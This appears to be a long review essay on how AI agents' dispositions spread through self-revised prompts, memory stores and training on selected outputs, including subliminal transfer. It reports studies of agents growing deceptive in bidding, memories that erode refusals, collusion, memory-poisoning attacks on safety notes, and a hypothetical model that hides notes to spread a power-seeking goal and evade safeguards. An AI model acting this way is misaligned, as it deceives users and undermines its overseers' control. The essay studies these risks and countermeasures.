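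After 12 rounds, the half of the agents with the most resources stays for the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own. Vallinder and Hughes ran ten generations, five times for each of three models. Average cooperation rose with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell with GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement.

Selection is only one possible cause of these trends. Retention could also contribute, because the survivors remain in the group. Newcomers are also told the aim of the game and that the better half will survive, so they can work out improvements themselves. Each newcomer is shown six strategies, so there is no single parent to compare it with.

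Variation bias may also have caused the trends. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out this explanation and suggested testing new agents against a fixed group. Pilgrim and colleagues added their neutral condition to address the same problem.

The initial level of cooperation may matter too. In the three Claude runs where cooperation grew, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two runs where it did not. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation has to start above some threshold to grow, but five runs are too few to establish this.

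The strategies also grew more complicated. One Claude strategy from the tenth generation included a rule for the final 14% of rounds, but agents did not know how long the game would last, so the rule never took effect.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has private information about what it can deliver. A client agent chooses between them based only on what they say. A bidding agent then reviews the session and revises its system prompt. An auditor that can see the private information counts false claims.

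The six models tested won more often after one revision and became more deceptive, even when their instructions did not mention deception. The table gives simple averages of the six results.

| Measure | Before revision | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one deceptive claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns with deceptive content | 48% | 63% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that no rare alternative can displace it once it is common. Their experiment does not test this, because each agent revises its prompt once and no agent's prompt spreads to others. In *Individuals*, Godfrey-Smith distinguishes reproduction from metamorphosis, in which one individual can become only one successor. If no individual can leave more than one successor, fitness can differ only when some leave none and the population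 shrinks. In the Price equation, the whole increase in deception would therefore belong to the transmission term. A test of stability would copy the winners, add a few honest agents, and measure whether the honest agents' share grew.

The experiment shows that one revision can affect behaviour beyond the situation that prompted it. Ying and colleagues took strategies developed in one bidding scenario and tested them in nine new scenarios. The Gemini and Qwen agents won every new contract when the revision instructions encouraged deception. Qwen won 67% when the instructions encouraged honesty, compared with 11% to 22% for unrevised agents.

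Revising an agent to be more honest doesn't guarantee that it will be. After revisions meant to encourage honesty, Gemini and Kimi were deceptive in a smaller share of turns, about 40%, but made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without such guidance.

### When the tasks change

An acquired disposition may not survive later rewrites, even if each copy of the file is perfect. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on Gemini 3.6 Flash and gave them blocks of 50 tasks of one kind, followed by blocks of another kind. The tasks included database questions, requests requiring software tools, and simulated science experiments. GEPA or Meta-Harness updated the agents during this sequence but received no signal that the kind of task had changed. After each block, the researchers tested the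 agents on separate tasks of every kind.

The table shows averages over four sequences of tasks, in percentage points of accuracy. The loss column counts declines on one kind of task while the agent worked on the others, both before and after that task's block. It excludes any gains in those periods, so the columns do not add up.

| Method | Gain right after a task's own block | Loss during other blocks | Final gain over the original agent |
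|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | 6.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

The clearest reversal was in the agent's tendency to ask users for missing information. One block contained requests that left out necessary details, and the original agent asked for them in only about 4% to 6% of cases. After GEPA revised the agent's prompt during that block, the agent asked in 29.8% of cases, and its accuracy was 15.5 points higher than the original agent's. The next block contained almost identical requests with all the details included, and the scoring penalised unnecessary questions. After GEPA rewrote the prompt again, the agent asked in only 11.2% of cases on requests with missing details, and its accuracy advantage shrank to 2.5 points.

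Meta-Harness produced an even larger reversal in a longer sequence, where the rate fell from 60.8% to 8.5%. It had written the rule about missing details into the prompt, memory and skill files, but this duplication did not protect the rule, because a single later edit replaced it in all three.

Rules can also interfere with kinds of tasks that the agent has not met yet. After two blocks of database questions, GEPA's prompt included an instruction to explore the available data before acting. When the agent was then tested on requests with missing details, which it had not worked on before, it tended to look things up instead of asking the user, and its accuracy was 6.8 points below the original agent's.

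Later in that sequence, GEPA condensed seven sections about databases from 3,386 characters to 1,034. The agent lost all of its 4-point gain on one database but kept 6 of the 7 points it had gained on another, even though the rules from that second database's block eventually made up only 14.7% of the prompt. So the amount of surviving text is a poor measure of how much of a disposition survives.

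Rewriting does not always cause such losses. When the tasks had little in common, GEPA once added new sections and kept all six earlier ones word for word, and the agent kept its earlier gains. But GEPA did not do this consistently. Mixing the kinds of task from the start did not solve the problem either. In the longest sequence, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points with separate blocks to 0.9 with mixed tasks, because rules for different tasks still competed for space in one prompt.

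Meta-Harness accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on the current tasks. This is only a partial safeguard, because it does not test whether the edit harms performance on earlier tasks. In the two sequences where the agent seemed most stable, the check rejected at least half of the proposed edits. Without it, the average loss during other blocks rose from 0.3 to 3.1 points in one sequence and from 0.5 to 5.5 in the other. The check preserved earlier dispositions mainly by preventing change.

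An operator who has saved an earlier prompt can restore it exactly, but the agent then loses the rules it acquired later. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that avoids this trade-off by leaving the prompt unchanged and storing lessons as separate memory items.

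## Selecting memories that later sessions read

When an agent stores its lessons as separate memory items, each item can spread or disappear without the others. An agent reads its whole system prompt in every session, but if it has thousands of notes, it reads only a few of them for each task. Its behavior therefore depends on which notes remain in the store and which of those the software retrieves.

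### How a memory store works

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied a simple kind of store, in which each note records a past task and what the agent did. It works in a loop:

1. A new task arrives, and the software retrieves the notes whose tasks most resemble it.
2. The model reads those notes as examples and carries out the task.
3. A rule decides whether the task and the agent's output become a new note.
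4. Another rule deletes some notes, such as those that the agent rarely retrieves.
5. The next task draws on the changed store.

The researchers tested three agents. One wrote code to query hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified network attacks. Each began with 100 or 180 notes. The table shows their success rates under four rules for adding notes.

| Which outputs become notes | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
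|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that agree with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. This alone doesn't prove inheritance, since similar tasks may call for similar answers. The researchers ran the driving agent again with the same retrieved tasks, but replaced its past answers with correct ones. The agent immediately did better, so the content of the notes mattered. When it stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened over time, as errors in old notes led to errors in new ones.

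### Notes as the units of selection

In this loop a note can have descendants even if nobody copies the agent. The agent reads the note, produces something similar, and stores the result as a new note. It is then more accurate to treat the note, rather than the agent, as the thing under selection. A note succeeds when it stays in the store and the software retrieves it. It has no effect on behaviour until a session reads it. Even if it affects a hundred sessions, it has descendants only if some of them write similar notes.

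Mi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Darwinian Memory*, built a store on this principle for agents that operate phone apps. Each note records a short sequence of actions and receives a score:

survival value = (reuse + bonus for new notes) × recency × reliability

Reuse is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of times the agent has used the note, so each further use adds less. Every failure lowers the reliability factor. Suppose one note has 20 uses and four failures, and another has five uses and no failures. If both are equally recent and four failures cut reliability to a third, the scores are about 1.0 and 1.8, so the note with fewer uses is less likely to be deleted.

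The agent occasionally ignores a good note and tries the task from scratch. If it succeeds in fewer steps, the new sequence overwrites the old one. The system raised success rates by 18.0% on average. Despite its name, it selects mostly by retaining notes and relies little on inheritance between them, because a fresh attempt does not build on the sequence it replaces.

The context also has limited room for notes. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) reports that new memories can displace or suppress useful older ones. If the software retrieves three notes per task, three near-copies of a note about deleting files quickly can take all three places and leave out the only note about asking first. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker can do this deliberately, by adding many near-duplicates of a safety note until the software merges or deletes the original.

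### Learning, inheritance and competition

Discussions of agent memory often run together three processes that call for different tests.

| Process | What happens | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | An agent changes its behaviour after its own experience | Compare the agent before and after |
| Inheritance | New agents come to resemble the agent whose notes they receive | Give identical new agents notes from agents with different experience |
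| Competition | One kind of note becomes more common because sessions keep, retrieve or rewrite it more | Compare its share with its share under random retrieval and deletion |

Learning and inheritance are especially easy to confuse when the weights are fixed. An agent that reloads its own notes and a new agent that receives a copy of them both combine the same model with the same text. Anything an agent learns and records in its notes can therefore be passed on, and whether it is depends on who copies the notes.

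In *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026) call a memory heritable if it lasts long enough for agents to reload it, influences behaviour, and can reach future agents. An inheritance channel must meet these conditions, but heredity also requires different agents to leave different notes. If every new agent loads the same file, that file is only a common cause of their behaviour, like shared weights.

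Inheritance is called Lamarckian when it passes on what was learned, after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Under Darwinian inheritance, as Lo and Zhao use the term, each line's behaviour stays the same, and the population adapts only because better-adapted lines grow faster.

Lo and Zhao's model compares the two after a change in the environment. Individuals choose between two actions, only one of which succeeds in each generation. The probability that the first action succeeds rises permanently from 40% to 60%, and the population then grows fastest if its members choose that action 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 already does so, while the others choose it 40% of the time. Lo and Zhao count the generations until the population recovers 99% of the growth it is losing.

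Darwinian inheritance takes about 145 generations, because the few well-adapted individuals first have to become common. Lamarckian inheritance takes about 22 if each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap. By then the gap is about a tenth of its original size, so the loss, which is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, is about a hundredth of what it was. Adding a search for better variants reduces the time to the 6.2 generations mentioned earlier.

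The speed of learning in this model includes copying fidelity. If an agent closes a fifth of the gap but its notes preserve only half of that improvement, its successor starts with a gap one tenth smaller. In this example, learning must close more than 7.8% of the gap per generation to beat selection alone in the long run. But Lamarckian inheritance can work even if no agent starts with the right behaviour, whereas Darwinian inheritance can't, because the model has no mutation to introduce that behaviour.

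Lo and Zhao also prove that agents that search and learn towards a wrong target approach it as quickly as they would have approached the right one, and that trying more variants only gets them there sooner. The population can still recover, because growth depends on real outcomes and some individuals have kept the right behaviour. Recovery is slow if the target is nearly right. With a target of 55% instead of 60%, their formula implies that the remaining loss halves about every 68 generations in the long run, compared with about every four under Darwinian inheritance in the original example. A company that fills its agents' memory according to customer ratings may have no unaffected agents from which to recover.

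### The argument for memetic spread

A meme is an idea or habit that spreads by imitation. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* argues that long-term memory could make a rare, harmful disposition common. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers will give models long-term memory because it is useful. It could be a store of notes, a shared codebase or workspace, or frequent retraining on recent events.
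2. Some sessions will have goals that the developer did not intend, even if most do not.
3. A session whose goal concerns long-term influence has a reason to make later sessions share it, so such goals are especially likely to enter memory.
4. Some later sessions will read these notes, adopt the goal and pass it on.
5. The goal will therefore become more common or stronger until the AI pursues it consistently.

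In Redwood Research's example, a model sometimes dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it responds in a minor, short-sighted way, but occasionally it writes a note that people cannot read, urging later sessions to improve AI welfare. Over many sessions, the concern might grow into a motive for taking power over the company. Testers might be unable to reproduce this before release, because the notes would result from a long history of selection.

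The second step supplies variation, the third differential success, and the fourth heredity. Much depends on the fourth, because a model can read a goal without adopting it. Suppose 50 sessions read each such note before someone deletes it. If 1% of them adopt the goal and write a similar note, each note leads to an average of 0.5 new ones, and the goal dies out. If 4% do, each note leads to two new ones, and the number of notes doubles every round. Even then, the goal's share of the store rises only if competing notes multiply more slowly.

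In 2025 Redwood Research called the risk "currently speculative". It knew of no clear examples and could not say which kind of memory would carry the goals. It expected developers to prevent accidental misuse of memory because they would notice it, and worried more about models that deliberately evade the safeguards. In October 2026, the experiments by Das and colleagues mentioned earlier provided evidence that later sessions can act on stored goals.

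### Harmful habits from ordinary experience

Other experiments have examined memories that contain no harmful goal. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a programming agent work through a set of software tasks for three rounds and summarise its strategies. They then gave it requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the success rate of the harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This shows that strategies recorded during one kind of work can change behaviour in another. The experiment used only one set of strategies, so it does not test whether successors of different agents would differ, or whether harmful strategies would spread and displace others.

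In a further test, Shao and colleagues wrote memories of past experiences for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each of the 40 cases, these memories suggested a shortcut that had earned good feedback. In one case, a medical agent with memories of often succeeding by reassuring people told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. Seven models acted against the interests of users or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Variation in the memories clearly affected behaviour, but the researchers wrote them, so the test cannot show how often such memories arise or survive.

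They also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. Nobody had planted the new note that changed its later behaviour. But the agent read the rating as information, and the store kept both successes and failures, so the refund note could change the agent's behaviour without outcompeting other notes.

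*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case that the notes themselves cause such changes. The study gave seven models memories drawn only from harmless web and household tasks, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. On one test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 51% when it kept adding notes as it worked. The rate was 38% when extra instructions of the same length replaced the notes, so prompt length explains little of the increase.

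The researchers attribute the effect to the successful notes, which mostly describe how to carry out a task and seldom when to refuse one. Retrieving more notes made the agents less safe, and none of the models returned to its original level of safety. Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem, but also made agents refuse harmless ones.

These results show that notes carry dispositions into new tasks, but they don't depend on competition between notes. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* explains how competition could add to the problem. If the store keeps notes according to task reward, it can favour those that led to a finished task, whether or not they are safe. Once it drops a safety rule, later sessions have no record that the rule existed. Such differential success is plausible, but showing it would require comparing the survival of notes that record cautious and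 careless behaviour in the same store.

### Rewards and imitation

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, studied how agents respond to a record of past rewards. In the experiment with individual agents, a model could solve mathematics problems by reasoning alone, which subtracted 0.2 units from its reward, or with a coding tool, which subtracted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on easy problems, which rarely needed the tool, and 5 on hard ones, which often did. The net reward for a correct answer on an easy problem was therefore 1.0 without the tool and 0.5 with it.

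The researchers gave each model between zero and five easy problems, then tested it on hard ones with its earlier choices and rewards still in the context. They had trained two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B to use the tool, one on pairs of better and worse responses (DPO) and the other with rewards (GRPO).

| Model | Tool use after 0 and 5 easy problems | Accuracy after 0 and 5 easy problems |
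|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 58.6%, 47.1% | 32.5%, 25.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2%, 24.8% | 54.8%, 50.3% |
| Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2%, 28.7% | 62.4%, 49.0% |
| Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3%, 17.2% | 59.2%, 45.2% |

The extra training raised tool use at first, but five easy problems erased its advantage in accuracy. The agents' choices varied and earned different rewards, and their history carried the effect into later choices. This is learning within each agent, since nobody gave its history to a successor. A comparison with equally long histories without rewards would show how much of the decline comes from the rewards.

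In each of the imitation experiment's three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude. In one version, each colluder's capital grew by 20% if at least four agents colluded and shrank by 20% otherwise. The other agents' capital stayed the same. After each round, every agent saw what all the others had done and earned.

With a threshold of four agents, 76.8% of the untrained agents initially colluded. Training against collusion reduced this to 57.1% with DPO and 35.7% with GRPO. Over the rounds, collusion became more common when the threshold was two or four, but declined, often almost to zero, when the threshold was six or eight. In one run with GRPO-trained agents, the number of colluders rose from five to seven and then to all eight.

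Agents behaved differently and some earned more, so the experiment had variation and differences in success. But they all read the same history, so no agent had a particular parent to resemble. Agents that earned more also did not produce more agents or notes. The agents might also have calculated their best move without imitating anyone, because colluding has the higher average payoff whenever the threshold is more likely than not to be met. To separate imitation from calculation, researchers could tell some agents how many others to expect to collude, without showing them any past behaviour.

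In a second group experiment, some agents bargained for a higher value and the others for a lower one. Agents in a small minority more often abandoned their assigned aim. Over six rounds, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini and untrained Qwen3-4B did this increasingly often, but those running on the DPO-trained model still rarely did, which suggests that experience does not always weaken trained behavior.

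Of these experiments, the one by Xiong and colleagues comes closest to combining the three conditions. Its notes differed in quality, errors passed from old notes to new ones, and some stores admitted only correct outputs. But good notes could help just by staying in the store, even if new notes inherited nothing from them. Researchers could measure how much inheritance contributes by having an agent without memory write all the new notes, applying the same filter, and comparing the results.

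### Loss through repeated summarising

Many agents also rewrite their notes to save space, and each rewrite is another chance for a selected habit to fade or change. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), researchers asked Claude to summarise 2,000 facts about drugs, cutting them from 111,000 characters to 3,000. The summary had room for only about 54 of the facts in their original wording.

Repeated summarising tends to lose rare details. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) calls this summarisation drift, and gives the example of a 350-turn history that goes through at least three rounds of summarising in a week. A rule that matters only when somebody wants to delete an archive could disappear this way.

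Summaries can also change a disposition in a consistent direction, which is a variation bias. In a hypothetical example from *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user's liking for mildly spicy food becomes a liking for spicy food and then a love of very spicy food. Perfect copying from then on would preserve the last version, which is no longer what the user wanted.

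How fast the errors grow is less certain. Lam and colleagues assume that each rewrite adds at most a fixed amount of error, so 100 rewrites add at most 100 times that amount. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts faster growth, because an error in one summary can affect which notes the agent retrieves when it writes the next.

Both papers recommend keeping the original records. If an agent corrects its summaries against the originals after every ten rewrites, Lam and colleagues' assumption implies that the error can't exceed about ten rewrites' worth, plus whatever the correction misses. But the originals preserve harmful notes along with useful ones, and they would keep an unusual goal that a summary might drop.

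### Interrupting inheritance

Redwood Research points out that if an AI was not seriously misaligned at release, its operator can almost always return it to that state. A full reset removes every note accumulated since then, including harmful ones that nobody has identified, but also the useful lessons. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the hospital agent succeeded in 38.9% of tasks when it added only correct outputs to its memory and in 16.9% when it kept its original notes. A reset could therefore lower such an agent's success rate by about 22 percentage points until it rebuilt its memory.

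Periodic resets limit the number of generations over which a habit can spread. If a habit starts in 0.1% of sessions and its share grows by 20% a week, the share reaches almost 10% after 25 weeks. With a reset every four weeks, the share never gets much above 0.2%. More frequent resets give more protection but leave the agent less time to benefit from what it learns.

Selective deletion does less harm. When Xiong and colleagues deleted notes that the hospital agent seldom retrieved, the store shrank from 1,012 notes to 302 and accuracy stayed at about 39%. But this rule keeps the notes that sessions read most, so it would not stop a bad habit recorded in a frequently read note. Deleting notes that had led to poor results raised accuracy to 42.7% when the software could check answers against the correct ones. When a language model judged the results instead, the same rule reduced the network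 agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Operators can also divide sessions among several stores. If nothing passes between the stores, a habit that arises in one of ten equal stores can reach only a tenth of the sessions. Cuadros and colleagues write that agents who share too little repeat one another's mistakes and miss one another's discoveries, while agents who share too much become alike and make the same mistakes together. They propose keeping most notes private and adding a note to the shared store only after a review, which takes time and depends on the reviewer's judgement.

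A session without memory cannot inherit anything from the notes, but it also loses whatever useful information they contain. Redwood Research suggests using such sessions to monitor agents that do have memory. The monitor may miss a bad action because it lacks context, and running it separately may cost more. The operator could also compare agents that have memory with these unaffected sessions, which would be like the individuals in Lo and Zhao's model that keep the right behaviour.

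An easier measure is to keep the notes but reduce their influence. Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and to decide independently. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

Each of these measures is incomplete if it covers only the notes. Redwood Research also counts shared codebases and workplace chats as long-term memory, and it is rarely practical for a company to erase those every few weeks.

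## Selecting outputs that become training data

If a developer trains a model on chosen outputs, the choice affects the weights used in every later session of that model. A selector first chooses among outputs without changing any weights, and gradient descent then makes the model more likely to write text like the chosen outputs. Unlike a memory file, what the model learns in training can't easily be erased.

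### One loop with several names

The full process is a loop:

1. A model writes several outputs for each request.
2. A selector, such as a test suite, a person or a second model, picks the best and discards the rest.
3. A developer trains a model to reproduce the chosen outputs.
4. The trained model writes the next set of outputs.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning usually means doing the first three steps with a model's own outputs. Expert iteration repeats the loop with each newly trained model. In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model, which is often larger. The developer may or may not filter those outputs first.

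For agents, an output is often the record of a whole task, including tool calls. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) describes filters that keep successful records and further checks that catch invalid tool calls and redundant steps. The teacher produces the records before the student's training starts, so developers can filter, rebalance and reuse them.

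The training step usually lowers this quantity:

loss = −average of log(probability that the model gives to a chosen output)

The discarded outputs don't appear in the formula. The selector influences the weights only by deciding which outputs do.

### How a preference compounds

The model skips confirmation in 5% of its outputs, but in about 56% of the outputs that a best-of-16 selector chooses. Suppose the company trains the model on the chosen outputs and repeats the loop. The result depends on what fraction of the difference between the model's usual outputs and the chosen ones carries over to the model through training. This fraction corresponds to heritability in the breeder's equation. The table gives the rate at which the model skips confirmation before any selection.

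| Rounds of training | Selection without training | Half the difference transmitted | All of it transmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 5% | 30.5% | 56% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 5% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Even if training transmits only half the difference, the rate passes 80% in three rounds, whereas without training it stays at 5%.

These figures assume that each round continues from the latest weights. If the company instead restarts from the original model every time, and training closes half the gap between that model's 5% rate and the rate in the chosen outputs, the rate levels off at 52.5%. Without a selector, restarting makes the habit fade. If a model skips confirmation in 56% of its outputs, the next three models would skip it in 30.5%, 18% and 11% of theirs.

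Experiments by Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, fit this pattern. They gave models traits such as sycophancy or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly trained fresh copies of the original model on the previous model's outputs, without selecting among them. The traits mostly faded or held steady. In another experiment, they started each round from the latest weights and trained the new model to prefer its predecessor's answers over the original model's. Some traits then grew steadily, in some runs to an extreme. The growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from the original model.

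The training sets were small, and a language model scored each trait on only 12 questions. As a trait grew, the writing also tended to get worse, becoming repetitive or, in one case, almost entirely emojis. Preference training damaged the writing less, so Roe and colleagues consider it the most worrying case.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves that repeatedly retraining a model on curated outputs optimises the model for the curators' preferences. In an experiment for *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image model retrained this way produced more and more aeroplanes, the category the selector preferred most.

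Even a weak preference can be enough. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Game*, use a standard formula in which the probability of choosing an output x from a pool is

e^(score of x) ÷ sum of e^(score) over the pool

If two outputs differ in score by 1, the selector picks the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. Suppose a habit raises an output's score by 1, and the trained model shows the habit as often as the selected outputs do. With only two outputs per request, the habit spreads from 5% of outputs to about 28% in five rounds and 80% in ten.

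### Training on an audience's choices

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) ran the loop once to study its side effects. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news articles. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority chose and discarded the other.

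The trained models usually won more than half the time against their untrained versions, with a win rate of up to 56.3%. GPT-4o then checked messages about new items for harmful content.

| Share of messages with the problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91%, 1.43% | 2.28%, 2.41% |
| Populism in campaign statements | 26.69%, 30.01% | 23.02%, 24.45% |
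| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70%, 6.97% | 5.08%, 6.41% |
| Harmful encouragement in posts | 1.60%, 1.69% | 0.98%, 1.24% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66%, 3.97% | 7.78%, 6.64% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The exception was the rate of disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell. El and Zou's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from a second method that also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. Disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, so most posts still contained none.

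El and Zou tested one case with real people, who also preferred sales pitches from Llama trained by the second method, choosing them over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

It is less clear how much of the harm came from the audience's choices. Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, although its sales pitches won only 0.08 points more often than an even split. Choosing between two messages can at most roughly double the rate of a rare fault. If the audience had always picked the message with disinformation, and training had transmitted this perfectly, the disinformation rate in Qwen's posts would have reached 3.3%, but it actually reached 3.97%. The excess could be chance, or training on the model's own messages may have changed its behaviour in ways unrelated to the audience. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would help distinguish these explanations.

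### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the examples so far, the chosen outputs visibly contain the behaviour that spreads. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also acquire a trait from data that seem unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A system prompt tells a teacher model that it loves cats, and the teacher continues sequences of numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers. A student trained on the rest, without the system prompt, may name cats more often when asked for its favourite animal.

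Part of the explanation is mathematical. Giving the teacher a new trait shifts its weights slightly, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. If the student started from the same weights, training it to imitate those numbers tends to move its weights in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues proved that, with this shared start, a small enough step of imitation training cannot take the student further from the teacher, as measured by the teacher's training objective, whatever the data contain.

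König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a change in a teacher model's behavior passes to its student. They weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests, had it answer only harmless ones, and used the answers to train a student that started from the same base model. Their transfer ratio is the increase in the student's rate of harmful answers, relative to a control student, divided by the increase in the teacher's rate.

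With the strongest intervention, the ratio was 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and 0.32 for Llama 2. But when a milder intervention raised the Llama teacher's rate from 1% to 45%, the student's rate reached only 5%, a ratio of 0.07 after allowing for the control. A single heritability would describe Llama badly, because the student inherited a much smaller share of the teacher's change under the milder intervention.

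The trait can also survive many generations. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three teachers to name the owl whenever they were asked to choose an animal. Each teacher started a line of ten students, all fresh copies of the same base model, and each student learned only from its predecessor's filtered numbers. The students named the owl in 55.6% of answers in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, while the base model never did so in 300 answers. After the first generation, each one kept on average about 90% of the previous one's rate. Nobody selected for owls along the way, so the trait was inherited without selection. Vo and colleagues had picked two of the three teachers because much of their data passed the filter, so typical teachers may transmit less.

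### How far transfer depends on a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student only if the two shared a base model or behaved very similarly. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this finding. After training on numbers written by teachers based on OLMo, another family of models, students based on Qwen named the teachers' favourite animals no more often than before.

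Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that the limit has exceptions. They trained many students under different settings and counted those that were more likely to name the teacher's animal than any control student was. The last column gives the median gain among the students counted.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
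|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models that differ in both | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared base, but it is usually much weaker without one. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

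Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, but Tang and colleagues observed it when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model.

A safety test could miss an inherited trait if it omits the system prompt used in training. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training system prompt, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%. In the experiment by Vo and colleagues, the tenth-generation students never named the owl without their usual system prompt. Their internal activity still differed from the base model's, however, and adding that difference to the base model's activity made it name owls in up to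 18.9% of answers.

### What a content filter can miss

A filter that checks texts one at a time can remove outputs that openly show a bad habit, but it may miss a signal spread over thousands of harmless ones. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number, so no single number would look suspicious. The replacement preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models and 5% to 36% in OLMo models.

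More practical behaviours can get past filters as well. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in student models trained on filtered records of agents using structured commands. It was 20.0 points higher than in a control when the agents' tool calls actually ran. Neither keyword filtering nor an auditing model prevented this, though results varied greatly between training runs.

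Filtering still helps when the problem is in the selected outputs rather than the teacher. If the original model skips confirmation in 5% of its outputs, removing those outputs stops the best-of-16 selector from filling the training set with them. But if the teacher skips confirmation in 56% of cases, a student from the same base may learn some of this behavior from the teacher's outputs on unrelated tasks. With a transfer ratio of 0.25, the student's rate would rise from 5% to about 18%.

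A developer who chooses a teacher for its mathematics results can pass on dispositions unrelated to that choice. Testing the student's behaviour is a better check than inspecting the data alone. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student whose teacher accepted risks of human harm to reach its goals did the same, while a student with a more cautious teacher chose the safer option. Comparing two such students shows whether they inherited the difference between their teachers. The tests should also cover related traits, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students can acquire a preference related to the teacher's, such as liking a different colour.

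### Published text in later training sets

Outputs can also enter training sets without a developer choosing them. People publish some AI answers and discard others, readers share some of what they find, and developers later collect web pages to train new models. This route is slower than deliberate distillation, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates from more than 5 million pages that the share of web pages containing AI text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. The share was lowest among the pages most central to the web's network of links, and lower on government and university sites than on commercial ones. A developer who favours central pages or government and university sites will collect less AI text than the overall figure suggests.

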